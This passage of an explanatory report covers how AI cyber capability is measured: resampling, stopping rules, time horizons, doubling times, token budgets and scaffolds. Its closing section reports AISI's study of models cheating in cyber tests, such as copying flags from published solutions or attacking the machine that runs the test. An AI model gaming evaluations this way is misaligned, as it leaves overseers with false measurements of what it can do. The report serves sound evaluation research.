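To show how uncertain its results are, AISI uses hierarchical resampling, which accounts for both the choice of tasks and the outcomes of the attempts. AISI applies it to time horizons, which are expressed in human task time, but it works for any average. A computer first draws tasks at random from the benchmark, allowing repeats, until the new set has as many tasks as the original. For each task drawn, it then picks at random from that task's recorded attempts, again allowing repeats, and recalculates the result.

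For example, an agent might succeed in 5 of 5 attempts at task A, 3 of 5 at task B and none of 5 at task C, for an average of 53%. One resample might draw task A twice and task B once, with four successes in five for task B, which would give an average of 93%. Another might draw task B once and task C twice, with two successes in five for task B, which would give an average of 13%. AISI repeats the procedure 1,000 times and shades the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

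Other testers resample only the tasks. *One Success Isn't Reliability*, for example, keeps all 20 outcomes for each task it draws. The choice makes little difference with hundreds of tasks and 20 attempts at each, but it could matter more with a small suite and five attempts per task.

Resampling only reuses results that the testers already have. If a model solved every task on every attempt, every resample would therefore give 100%, and the uncertainty would appear to be zero. Milletarì and Kundu also warn that estimated standard errors fall to zero when all the attempts at a task succeed or all fail. In such cases, the bound for a perfect record is a better guide.

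### Stopping when the estimate is precise enough

Most testers fix the number of attempts in advance and use the same number for every task. This wastes attempts on tasks whose results are already clear, but stopping whenever the results look good would be worse. Suppose testers repeat a task until the agent first succeeds, then report the success rate as one divided by the number of attempts. For an agent with a true success rate of 10%, the reported rate would average about 26%.

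In August 2026, AISI released optstop, a free tool for deciding during a test when to stop. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) explains the method. After each batch of attempts, optstop calculates a credible interval, a range that contains the true success rate with a stated probability, given the results and some starting assumptions. It does this for single tasks and for groups of tasks, and in each case stops when the interval becomes narrower than a limit the tester has chosen. Pilditch's main test used 97% intervals and limited their total width to 5 percentage points.

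That standard is demanding for pass-or-fail tasks. By the usual formula, an agent that succeeds half of the time would need about 1,900 attempts at one task before its 97% interval was that narrow. Optstop therefore has a second rule, which stops the test when the interval has almost stopped shrinking. Intervals always shrink more slowly as attempts accumulate, so an estimate can still be quite uncertain when this rule applies. AISI's *Optimal stopping* goes too far when it describes this as the point where the data has "nothing more to tell us". Optstop records which rule ended each test, so readers can check.

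Early stopping is riskiest when a model succeeds very rarely, since the test might end just before the first success. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the width of the interval by five before comparing it with the limit. With a limit of 5 percentage points, the interval has to be narrower than 1 percentage point before testing can stop.

Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, covering three kinds of score at low, middling and high performance. Each setting had about 200 questions with 10 repeats, or about 2,000 planned trials. Pilditch ran every trial, and optstop recorded when it would have stopped. Stopping then would have avoided between 57% and 97% of the trials, and 81% on average. The scores at the stopping points differed from the final scores by 0.6 percentage points on average and 2.2 at most.

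The savings in cybersecurity would probably be smaller. The nine settings used tests of mathematics, general knowledge and writing. Savings were highest for continuous scores, which carry more information per trial than a pass or a failure, and were 59% to 84% for pass-or-fail tests. Pilditch also expects smaller savings when a test has fewer tasks or repeats. AISI's 96 private CTF tasks come to 480 trials at five attempts each, and a cyber range with only ten attempts has very few to cut. But attempts at a range are expensive enough that saving even two or three would be worthwhile.

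The nine settings didn't trigger the safeguard for very low success rates, since even the weakest model scored about 5%. Pilditch tested it separately in a simulation of pass-or-fail scores. Intervals that should have contained the true rate 94% of the time did so only about 80%. Testers who need to rule out a dangerous ability would be wise to treat the intervals as somewhat too narrow.

Optstop also requires testers to present tasks in random order. If the tasks ran from easiest to hardest, as in a list sorted by human solve time, the tool could stop after a series of easy successes. Even in random order, some tests in Pilditch's study would have ended before every question had come up once. A cyber test that ended this early could easily miss its few expert-level tasks. Pilditch recommends grouping tasks by anything likely to affect performance, such as difficulty, and optstop then decides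 separately when to stop testing each group.

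## How are solve records turned into a time horizon?

A model's average success rate depends on which tasks are in the suite. Adding twenty easy tasks would raise it without making the model any better. A time horizon reduces this problem by relating each result to how long the task takes a human. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR introduced the method for software tasks in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, and security researchers have since adopted it.

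### Fitting the curve

Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks. In one of the shortest, which takes a person about 3 seconds, the model picks the shell script out of four file names. In one of the longest, which takes a person 8 hours, the model makes a program for testing trading strategies run much faster. Each model tried each task about eight times, and the researchers recorded every attempt as a success or a failure. For each task with a graded score, they first chose a pass mark based on what people had achieved. A CTF task needs no pass mark, because the agent either submits the flag or doesn't.

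The next step is to fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from nearly 100% for very short tasks to nearly 0% for very long ones. Its formula is:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the human task time, h is the task time at which the probability of success is 50%, and b is the slope, or how steeply that probability falls as tasks get longer. The logarithms make every doubling of task time an equal step, so going from 15 to 30 minutes counts the same as going from 4 to 8 hours. The fitted values of h and b are the ones that make the recorded successes and failures most probable.

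In the invented records below, an agent has made 20 attempts at tasks of each length.

| Human task time | Solved, out of 20 | Observed success rate | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 18 | 90% | 92% |
| 30 minutes | 17 | 85% | 83% |
| 1 hour | 14 | 70% | 69% |
| 2 hours | 10 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6 | 30% | 31% |
| 8 hours | 3 | 15% | 17% |
| 16 hours | 2 | 10% | 8% |

The best fit is h = 2 hours and b = 0.8, so the agent's 50% horizon is 2 hours. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. Dividing this by the slope of 0.8 gives about 1.73, so the 80% horizon is 1.73 doublings below 2 hours. That is 120 / 2^1.73, or about 36 minutes. This figure comes from the fitted curve, and no task in the table takes exactly that long.

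The ratio between the two horizons depends only on the slope. In this example, the 80% horizon is 3.3 times shorter than the 50% horizon. For real models, Kwa and colleagues found that it was 4 to 6 times shorter, which corresponds to slopes of roughly 0.7 to 0.5. One tester could therefore report a horizon of 2 hours and another a horizon of 30 minutes for the same model because they chose different success levels.

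A 99% horizon, which would be about 2 minutes in the example, would be more relevant to someone who needs a dependable agent. METR doesn't report one because measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. If 2 in every 100 short tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent would solve only 98% of them.

Kwa and colleagues also give less weight to tasks that resemble one another. They divide each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so nine variants of one puzzle count as much as three unrelated puzzles.

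The method is adapted from item response theory, which exam designers use to estimate a question's difficulty from how well people answer it. METR instead uses human time as the measure of difficulty, which gives a result in hours and minutes. This relies on tasks getting steadily harder for AI as human time increases. Nguyen and Fithian found that this doesn't happen between about 2 and 30 minutes. In that range, a small improvement in a model can lengthen its horizon a great deal. They recommend reading horizons alongside plots that show how well the fitted curve matches the results. The 16-minute horizon that AISI estimated for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is in this range, although cyber tasks may not follow the pattern of software tasks.

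### What a horizon doesn't promise

A 2-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take humans. The agent's own working time is usually much shorter, which METR says is largely because agents take fewer actions. For example, they often write a program in one go and have less to look up.

A model's success rate can also vary widely among tasks of similar length, so a 50% horizon of 2 hours doesn't mean that it has an even chance on every 2-hour task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it solved about a third every time, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone with a particular 2-hour task would learn more from running GPT-5 on it a few times than from the horizon.

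By a long task, METR means work such as fixing a complex system in which each repair reveals a new problem. It would count 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people, or many copies of a model, could share the work. By the same reasoning, a contest board with thirty one-hour puzzles counts as thirty one-hour tasks, not one 30-hour task, even if a team spends 30 hours on it.

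The length of a horizon depends on whose solve times the testers use. On a small set of real fixes to METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. The models did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would. At those ratios, a 2-hour horizon in contractors' time would be about 7 to 24 minutes in maintainers' time.

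### From horizons to doubling times

To measure progress, researchers plot each leading model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon. A straight line on this scale means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time.

The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that in Lyptus Research's 2026 study of cyber tasks, the 50% horizon rose from 30 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about 3 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex in 2026, with 2 million tokens per task. This 360-fold increase is about 8.5 doublings in seven years, or one roughly every 10 months. Lyptus's fitted line, which also uses the models in between, gives a doubling time of 9.8 months for the whole period and 5.7 months for the period since 2024.

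AISI applies the method to its private suite at the 80% level, with 2.5 million tokens per task. In November 2025, it estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when the first reasoning models (which write out their working before they answer) appeared. Starting from Claude Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes, the horizon after a year would be about 45 minutes at the slower rate and 94 minutes at the faster one.

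Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI says it isn't clear whether their results are an isolated jump or part of a new, faster trend.

AISI's line rests on only a few models, so a single unusual one could change the slope a lot. AISI tested this by leaving out each model in turn and refitting the line. The doubling time before Mythos Preview stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, or growth of 5.3-fold to 7.6-fold a year. This is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on any one model. But every fit used the same tasks and human times, so the test couldn't detect errors in those.

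Peters found a doubling time of about 5 months in his 2025 study, in which the best models had a 50% horizon of 6 minutes. The horizons lay close to his fitted line, with an R² of 0.94, where 1 is a perfect fit. The close fit shows that growth was steady by his measure, but not that his largely AI-assisted time estimates were correct. He also ran each model only once per task, so luck may have affected individual horizons. He suspects this is why o4-mini, a small model, came out slightly ahead of larger ones.

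Kwa and colleagues estimated that the time horizon for software doubled every 207 days, or about 7 months, from 2019 to early 2025, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. More recent estimates are shorter. AISI calculated from METR's results that the 80% horizon for software had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, excluding Mythos Preview. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put METR's latest figure at about 3.6 months. The best public models now have 50% horizons of up to 27 hours.

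| Study | Tasks | Doubling time | Horizon of the leading or named model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, 2025 | software | 7 months since 2019 | 110 minutes at 50% (o3) |
| Peters, 2025 | cyber, public | about 5 months | 6 minutes at 50% |
| AISI, November 2025 and February 2026 | cyber, private | 8 months, then 4.7 months | 16 minutes at 80% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| Lyptus, 2026, as reported by The Decoder | cyber, public | 9.8 months since 2019, 5.7 since 2024 | about 3 hours at 50% |
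| Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | mostly software | about 3.6 months | up to 27 hours at 50% |

The two studies' horizons differ far more than their recent doubling times, partly because the horizons are measured at different success levels. Lyptus's 3-hour horizon at 50% success would be roughly 30 to 45 minutes at 80%, if the ratio that Kwa and colleagues found for software also holds for cyber tasks. The models that reached 3 hours also came out about four months after Claude Sonnet 4.5. At AISI's rate of one doubling every 4.7 months, a 16-minute horizon would grow to about 30 minutes in that time. After both adjustments, the two studies roughly agree.

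A model's time horizon also depends on the kind of work being tested. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other kinds of work, including self-driving and operating a computer, and found similar exponential growth but very different horizons. A model's software horizon therefore can't be used as an estimate of its cyber horizon, even when both are growing at about the same rate.

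Calculating a doubling time from two different studies would also be a mistake. Peters's best model came out in April 2025, and Lyptus's best models came out about ten months later. Going from Peters's 6 minutes to Lyptus's 3 hours in that time would take almost five doublings at about two months each, much faster than either study found. Peters's own rate would give only two doublings, so most of the apparent jump must come from differences in method.

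### Is the doubling time more reliable than the horizon?

Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the trend than in any single model's horizon. Tasks that take humans the same time vary widely in difficulty for AI, so if a suite happens to contain tasks that are easy for AI, every model's horizon will be longer, but the doubling time won't necessarily change.

A reanalysis of METR's data, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026), supports this. METR treats each human time as exact, although it may be an average of only a few attempts. When the reanalysis added the uncertainty in the human times to the calculation, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were much less stable. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. An error in the human times as large as the typical difference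 between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 2-hour horizon could be anything from 52 minutes to 4.6 hours.

ErnestScribbler also notes that METR may have assigned its harder tasks to stronger people, which would distort the doubling time. The available data couldn't confirm or rule this out. If METR did so, the human times for hard tasks would be too short compared with those for easy tasks, and true progress would be faster than METR's estimate.

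An error of this kind may have affected Kwa and colleagues' results when they applied the method to SWE-bench Verified, a public collection of real software problems. The time horizon doubled about every 70 days there, compared with every 143 days on METR's own tasks for models released in 2024. The human times in SWE-bench Verified are estimates for an engineer who has already spent a few hours learning the code. Kwa and colleagues suggest that these estimates may be shorter than the time a contractor would need, especially on the easier tasks. Weaker models mostly solve easy tasks, so this would make their measured horizons too short and make later growth look faster than it was.

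AISI's cyber suite has few human timings for its longest tasks, so it could have a similar problem, and leaving out one model at a time wouldn't reveal it. The agreement with METR's software trend is somewhat reassuring because the two organisations use different tasks, but METR also has few human timings for long tasks. Only 5 of the 31 long tasks in the suite it introduced in January had measured human times (METR, 2026).

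### Why the method fails at the top of a suite

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that the curve can't be used to estimate a horizon unless the model fails some tasks. If it solves every task, the results show that its horizon is long but not how long.

Suppose the longest task in a suite takes people 12 hours and an agent solves every task on every attempt. The following two curves fit these results almost equally well.

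| | Steep curve | Gentle curve |
|---|---|---|
| Slope per doubling of task time | 5 | 0.8 |
| Predicted success on 12-hour tasks | 99.3% | 99.4% |
| 80% horizon | 20 hours | 301 hours |
| 50% horizon | 24 hours | 1,000 hours |

The agent starts to fail at tasks slightly longer than 12 hours on the steep curve, while on the gentle one it still succeeds half the time at tasks that would take a person about six months of full-time work. Only longer tasks could show which curve is right. More attempts at the 12-hour tasks would help little, because both curves predict that nearly all of them will succeed.

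AISI's suite, whose tasks run up to 12 hours, is close to this point. Mythos Preview solved all six of the suite's tasks of 8 hours or more on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. AISI says its tasks aren't long enough to show how sharply the models' reliability would fall on longer ones.

A single hard task can therefore greatly affect the result. When AISI resamples its tasks to calculate error ranges, each task is missing from about 37% of the draws. In draws without the sixth long task, GPT-5.5 has a perfect record on the other long tasks, and the curve can place its horizon far beyond 12 hours. This is why the upper ends of AISI's ranges for the newest models are so high.

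AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens makes the models fail more often. Without it, they succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. AISI accepts that the limit understates what the models can do, but uses it so that old and new models face the same conditions. Its figures for the newest models are therefore best read as horizons at that limit, not as the longest tasks those models could complete.

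METR ran into the same problem with software, and by May 2026 it was warning that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable on its suite. The uncertainty was already wide for Claude Opus 4.6. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the model's 50% horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The ends of the interval are 3.6 doublings apart, or about 15 months of progress at 4.2 months per doubling. The interval is also lopsided, since its upper end is 5.5 times the estimate and its lower end is a little under half of it.

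Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. After the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra called the software forecasts much too conservative. In November, METR reported 27 hours, only slightly above the January prediction, but it had changed its tasks by then, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

An uncertain horizon for the newest model also makes the trend uncertain, because points at the end of a line have the most influence on its slope. AISI's suite can show that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are above the old trend, but it can't reliably show how far above, and the new doubling time depends on that distance.

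The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks, as METR did in its November update. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new tasks would take people far longer than the original ones, but their human times are estimates. METR also added tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The horizon for tasks with checkable answers, which include CTF tasks, may therefore be a poor indicator of how well a model does on more open-ended work.

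METR's review of capability measures describes another option, in which testers give the agent a graded score and find out how long people need to reach the same score, instead of only recording whether the agent passed. METR says this uses the data much more efficiently. Graded scoring doesn't work for a task with a single flag, which has no score between failure and success. Cyber ranges give partial credit, but AISI had only two when it made its estimates.

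AISI has since compared models without estimating a time horizon. In July 2026, it measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by comparing success rates on 70 of its tasks. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. Measuring the lag this way requires an older model with a similar success rate, but no human solve times or fitted curve. Like a time horizon, it is less informative when models solve nearly every task, because two such models will appear equal even if one is much stronger.

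AISI's tests in late 2026 put more weight on cyber ranges. *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), a warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), followed a cyber range result rather than a new time horizon estimate.

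## How much does the token budget change the result?

AISI's time horizons come from attempts capped at 2.5 million tokens. If an agent reaches the cap without finding the flag, the attempt counts as a failure, even though the agent might have solved the task with more tokens.

In this invented example, an agent attempts one task ten times, with a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt. Six attempts succeed, after 2, 3, 4, 6, 18 and 41 million tokens. The table below shows what a tester would have found with lower limits.

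| Token limit | Solved, out of 10 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0 | 0% |
| 2.5 million | 1 | 10% |
| 10 million | 4 | 40% |
| 50 million | 6 | 60% |

With the 2.5-million-token limit, the agent fails nine times, and all nine attempts get the same score. Five of them would have succeeded with more tokens, while the other four would have failed even with twenty times as many.

A tester doesn't have to run a separate test for each row, because attempts at the highest limit contain the information for all the lower ones:

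success rate at t tokens = attempts that found the flag within t tokens / all attempts

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a June 2026 paper from AISI, calculates success rates in this way and plots them as a curve. The method assumes that the agent works the same way whatever the limit. An agent that knows it has a small budget might hurry, and its true success rate would then differ from the one on the curve. If the curve is still rising at the highest limit, the success rate there is a lower bound on what the model could achieve with more tokens.

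### What happened when AISI raised the limit

Recent models made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times as large as testers typically allow, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026. AISI and Irregular each tested newer and older models on some of their private tasks, with limits of 50 million tokens at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. About 8% of AISI's tasks could be solved with 50 million tokens but not with 10 million. According to the same paper, larger budgets used to make little difference because many earlier models lost track of what they had done or couldn't recover from mistakes, so extra tokens mostly added to the cost.

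AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In its example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That is a 25-fold increase, or about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling would add about 5.4 points. But each doubling adds twice as many tokens to the budget as the one before. Going from 25 to 50 million tokens would add the same 5.4 points as going from 2 to 4 million, but would use up to 25 million extra tokens per attempt instead of up to 2 million.

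The June paper analyses results for ten models, released between April 2025 and April 2026, on 71 of AISI's CTF tasks. Each model made five attempts per task with up to 50 million tokens, and it learned whether a submitted flag was correct. The curves for all ten models were still rising at the token limit.

The paper's threshold for "still rising" is low, however. It counts a curve as rising if the success rate grows by at least 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, measured over the last doubling. That is a gain of 0.3 points between 25 and 50 million tokens, and since each model made 355 attempts, two late successes were enough to meet it. The 8% of tasks that needed more than 10 million tokens are better evidence that the token limit matters.

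Extra tokens help more in some fields than in others. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, all the models in the June paper stopped improving within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software problems, raising the limit from 16 million to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 points on average. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 report on the same research, suggests that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work. Security tasks usually allow this, because an agent can run an exploit and see whether it works.

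### One long attempt or several short ones

A tester or an attacker can use 50 million tokens on one long attempt or divide them among several short ones. The better choice depends on how many tokens an attempt needs before it can succeed. The table below compares task A, the task in the first table, with an invented task B. No attempt at task B succeeds within 10 million tokens, but half succeed within 50 million. Each figure is the chance of at least one success, assuming that attempts are independent and the observed success rates are exact.

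| How the agent uses 50 million tokens | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 attempt of 50 million | 60% | 50% |
| 5 attempts of 10 million | 92% | 0% |
| 20 attempts of 2.5 million | 88% | 0% |

On task A, starting over works better than continuing at length with an attempt that has gone wrong, but on task B, short attempts fail however many the agent makes. The Last Ones resembles task B. No model that AISI tested completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens, so ten attempts of 10 million tokens each would presumably all have failed, even though their total equals one attempt of 100 million.

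The June paper compared the two strategies on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. TerminalBench, in which agents work through a command line, is the most similar to a CTF contest. With a total budget of 10 million tokens, the average success rate was 65.7% for a single attempt and 72.0% for ten short ones. The short attempts did worse until the total budget reached between 5 and 10 million tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions that the models answered without tools, short attempts began to do better at about 219,000 tokens, and their advantage eventually reached 19 points.

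Newer models generally gained less from dividing the token budget among several attempts, and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse on TerminalBench with ten short attempts than with one long one. The paper suggests that newer models get more out of a single long attempt. If this also holds for security tasks, giving every model many short attempts will increasingly favour older models.

### Longer tasks need more tokens

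A token limit mostly affects long tasks, so it distorts results more than if it affected all tasks equally. For the July report, AISI found the fewest tokens with which any agent had solved each of 78 CTF tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. Even by this measure, tasks that take people longer needed more tokens. AISI concludes that the work itself requires a minimum number of tokens, and that the extra tokens used on longer tasks aren't just waste.

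The relationship between human time and tokens is a power law, meaning one is proportional to the other raised to a fixed exponent. AISI puts the exponent at roughly 0.7 to 1.0 but doesn't specify which quantity it applies to. Doubling the length of a task multiplies the tokens by 1.6 to 2 if the exponent applies to human time, or by 2 to 2.7 if it applies to tokens.

AISI's examples fit the second reading better. It says an agent needs thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for a one-hour task and billions for a week's work. From a minute to an hour, human time grows 60-fold, and tokens in these examples grow roughly a thousandfold. Tokens would grow by at most 60-fold on the first reading and by up to about 350-fold on the second. The examples are round numbers, so they are too imprecise to show which reading is correct.

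The examples also don't fit the newest models well. Claude Mythos Preview solved even AISI's longest tasks within 2.5 million tokens, though the examples imply that a one-hour task should already need millions. AISI notes that the minimum number of tokens needed for a task may change as models improve, and this result suggests that it already has. The data also leave out tasks that no agent solved within the limit, since they have no known minimum to plot. If these are mostly long tasks that need many tokens, the true relationship is steeper than the fitted one.

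Whatever the exact exponent, an agent with a fixed budget runs out of tokens on the longest tasks first. A strong model's time horizon depends on those tasks, so a low limit shortens its horizon more than a weak model's, because the weak model fails the long tasks anyway.

### Time horizons at different budgets

The effect on time horizons is large.

| Model | Success level | Horizon with the smaller budget | Horizon with the larger budget |
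|---|---|---|---|
| One recent leading model (AISI) | 80% | about 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens | about 4 hours at 50 million |
| The frontier in mid-2026 (AISI) | 80% | about 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens | about 14 hours at 50 million |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (Lyptus) | 50% | 3.1 hours at 2 million tokens | 10.5 hours at 10 million |

The 14-hour figure is the least certain of AISI's four because it is longer than any task in the suite. In May, AISI couldn't calculate a horizon without the 2.5-million-token limit. The July estimates use a 50-million-token limit and a fitting method that penalises extreme values. This method gives a finite horizon even for a model that rarely fails, but the result then depends partly on the strength of the penalty. It is safer to conclude that the larger budget lengthens the frontier horizon severalfold than to conclude that the increase is exactly sevenfold.

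The budget also affects how fast models appear to improve. For models released in the year before July 2026, AISI's fitted trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Suppose a leading model has a horizon of 15 minutes at the lower budget and 30 minutes at the higher one, and its successor a year later has horizons of 2 hours and 14 hours. The horizon has then grown 8-fold at the lower budget, doubling every 4 months, and 28-fold at the higher one, doubling every 2.5 months. Both rates are correct for their budgets, and AISI's earlier estimate of a doubling every 4.7 months is for 2.5 million tokens.

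The trend is steeper at the high limit because newer models gain more from extra tokens. In the June paper's results on AISI's CTF tasks, the newest model was about 49 percentage points more likely than the oldest to find the flag in at least two of five attempts at a task of average difficulty. Among tasks that models could solve by this standard, the success rate rose by about 22 points, and the number of tokens the models wrote per solve fell by about three-quarters. Success rates rose most on hard tasks, while token use fell most on easy ones.

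AISI says that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of the tasks in these averages, depending on the suite.

The Decoder reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon in the Lyptus test more than tripled when its budget rose from 2 to 10 million tokens. That is an increase of about 69% for each doubling of the budget, broadly in line with the increase of about 57% at the frontier in AISI's figures.

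Some of the Lyptus increase may come from second attempts rather than the larger token budget. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an unsigned online summary of the study, says that Lyptus reran only the tasks that the model had failed. A model that solves a task half the time would solve it 75% of the time if it could retry after a failure, even with the same token limit.

By a rough calculation, a second chance alone would lengthen the 50% horizon by a factor of 2.4 to 3.4, compared with the reported increase of 3.4. This assumes that tasks of the same length were all equally hard for the model, and that its success rate fell with task length as gradually as Kwa and colleagues found for software. The real effect of a second chance is probably much smaller, since models tend to fail the same tasks repeatedly. Rerunning every task at 10 million tokens, including the ones the model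 had solved, would have separated the effect of the second chance from that of the larger budget.

According to The Decoder, Lyptus's researchers think the result suggests they are still underestimating the rate of progress. But rerunning one model can show only that its own horizon was too short. If a budget of 10 million tokens lengthened older models' horizons by the same factor, the doubling time would stay the same. AISI's comparison of older and newer models is better evidence about the rate of progress.

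### Is a low limit still worth using?

AISI argues that its limit of 2.5 million tokens keeps results comparable over time and horizons measurable. Comparability is a good reason to keep that limit for a series of results that began with it, because a model tested at 50 million tokens would look better than a predecessor tested at 2.5 million even if the two were equally good.

Measurability is a weaker reason for a low limit. A low limit keeps the suite useful for longer, but only as a measure of what a model can do with few tokens. That is still worth knowing because, according to the June paper, results at low budgets show what attackers with few resources could achieve. But a government that wants to know what a well-funded attacker could do needs results at high budgets, and probably harder tasks too.

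Large token budgets are fairly affordable for CTF tasks. In March, AISI reported an average cost of about $10 per attempt with a 50-million-token limit, and a maximum below $60. At that average, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model. Cost is a bigger obstacle for longer tests, some of which needed hundreds of millions of tokens by August, according to AISI. Developers were also releasing models so quickly that testers had less time to run these tests.

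The main argument against giving every model the same low token limit is that it understates the newest models' abilities most, because they make the best use of a larger budget. A decision-maker could conclude that a model lacks a dangerous capability when the testers just stopped it too soon.

Testers who can afford the high limit can also read the result at 2.5 million tokens from the same attempts, so they can continue the old series and publish the higher figure next to it. Older models that they tested only at the low limit would need new attempts, which may be impossible if the developer has withdrawn the model.

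### How testers now choose a budget

AISI now tests leading models at several token budgets, including very large ones for the hardest tasks, and reports how reliable each model is and how hard a task it can solve at each budget. It is also trying to define a "minimum informative budget", beyond which more tokens don't help a model solve harder tasks, and to forecast results at large budgets from attempts at smaller ones. Reliable forecasts would save a lot of money, but they are hardest to make when a task needs a minimum number of tokens. On task B, every attempt at up to 10 million tokens fails, so those attempts give no sign of the successes at larger budgets.

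Irregular proposes choosing a token limit by cost per success, the same measure as cost-of-pass. If the limit is very low, the agent rarely succeeds, so the cost per success is high. If it is very high, the agent uses many tokens on attempts that have already gone wrong. In the first invented record, the agent uses 24.5 million tokens per success at the 2.5 million limit, about 19 million at the 10 million limit and about 46 million at the 50 million limit. The agent uses the fewest tokens per success at the 10 million limit, but a tester who adopted that limit would miss a third of the successes. Cost per success is therefore more useful for estimating what an attack would cost than for measuring the most a model can do.

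Some budgets are far larger than AISI's 50 million tokens. According to AISI, a recent model used up to 1 billion tokens on MirrorCode, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. The model made progress that earlier models could not, on work that would have taken a human engineer weeks.

AISI's CTF data in the June and July studies cover models released up to April 2026. They don't include the considerably stronger models in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), so the token budget could have a larger or smaller effect on today's best models.

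### Scaffolds can also hold a model back

A larger budget helps only if the scaffold lets the model use it. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and the lowest limit among the models in the June paper's main experiment was 200,000 tokens. An agent that adds 5,000 tokens to its record every round would reach that limit after 40 rounds, having used about 4 million tokens, including those it reread. Without some way to shorten the record, it would have to stop there, even with a budget of 50 million.

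AISI's scaffold avoids this problem by having the model replace the older part of the record with a summary, a technique called compaction. The model may lose a detail it needs later, but it can continue working. A limit on the number of actions can have the same effect as a small token budget. *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* allowed agents only 15 tool calls on one of its collections of CTF tasks, which may have contributed to the low horizons it reported.

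AISI generally uses a simple scaffold and acknowledges that a stronger one would produce better results. The June paper also calls its findings a conservative lower bound, because it used one general-purpose design and no elaborate search strategies. An outside tester can instead use the scaffold a developer built for its own model. In Irregular's *Model Evaluation* of GPT-5.3-Codex, the model worked in Codex CLI, OpenAI's programming agent, with up to 1,000 tool calls per attempt. Using the developer's scaffold probably comes closer to measuring the model's full ability, but it makes comparisons between developers harder, because a difference in scores may come from the scaffolds.

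Even a shared scaffold doesn't fully isolate the model's contribution, because its design may suit one model better than another. In its March study, AISI compared models with the same type of scaffold and concluded that the ability to use a large token budget depends on the model. However, it couldn't determine how much of the improvement came from the model and how much from the scaffold.

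## When does a recorded solve or failure mislead?

A CTF score doesn't show how an agent got the flag or why it failed. The agent may have copied the flag from a published solution, which is a false success, or its tools may never have worked, which is a false failure. Testers can find both by reading the transcript, the full record of the agent's commands, their output and any reasoning the model wrote down.

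A false success distorts solve times as well as success rates. An agent may need less than a minute to copy the flag of a 12-hour task from a website. That would probably be the fastest solve in the test, and it would count as evidence, in any time horizon calculated from the results, that the agent can do work that takes an expert 12 hours.

### Solves that take a shortcut

In July 2026, AISI published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study of how often models try to cheat in its own cyber tests. It defines cheating as an action outside a task's scope or against its explicit rules, by which a model tries to reach its goal through a route the task wasn't meant to allow. The scope matters because a hacking task asks the model to attack a target, but attacking the computer that runs the test is cheating. AISI uses the word without implying that the model meant to deceive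 anyone.

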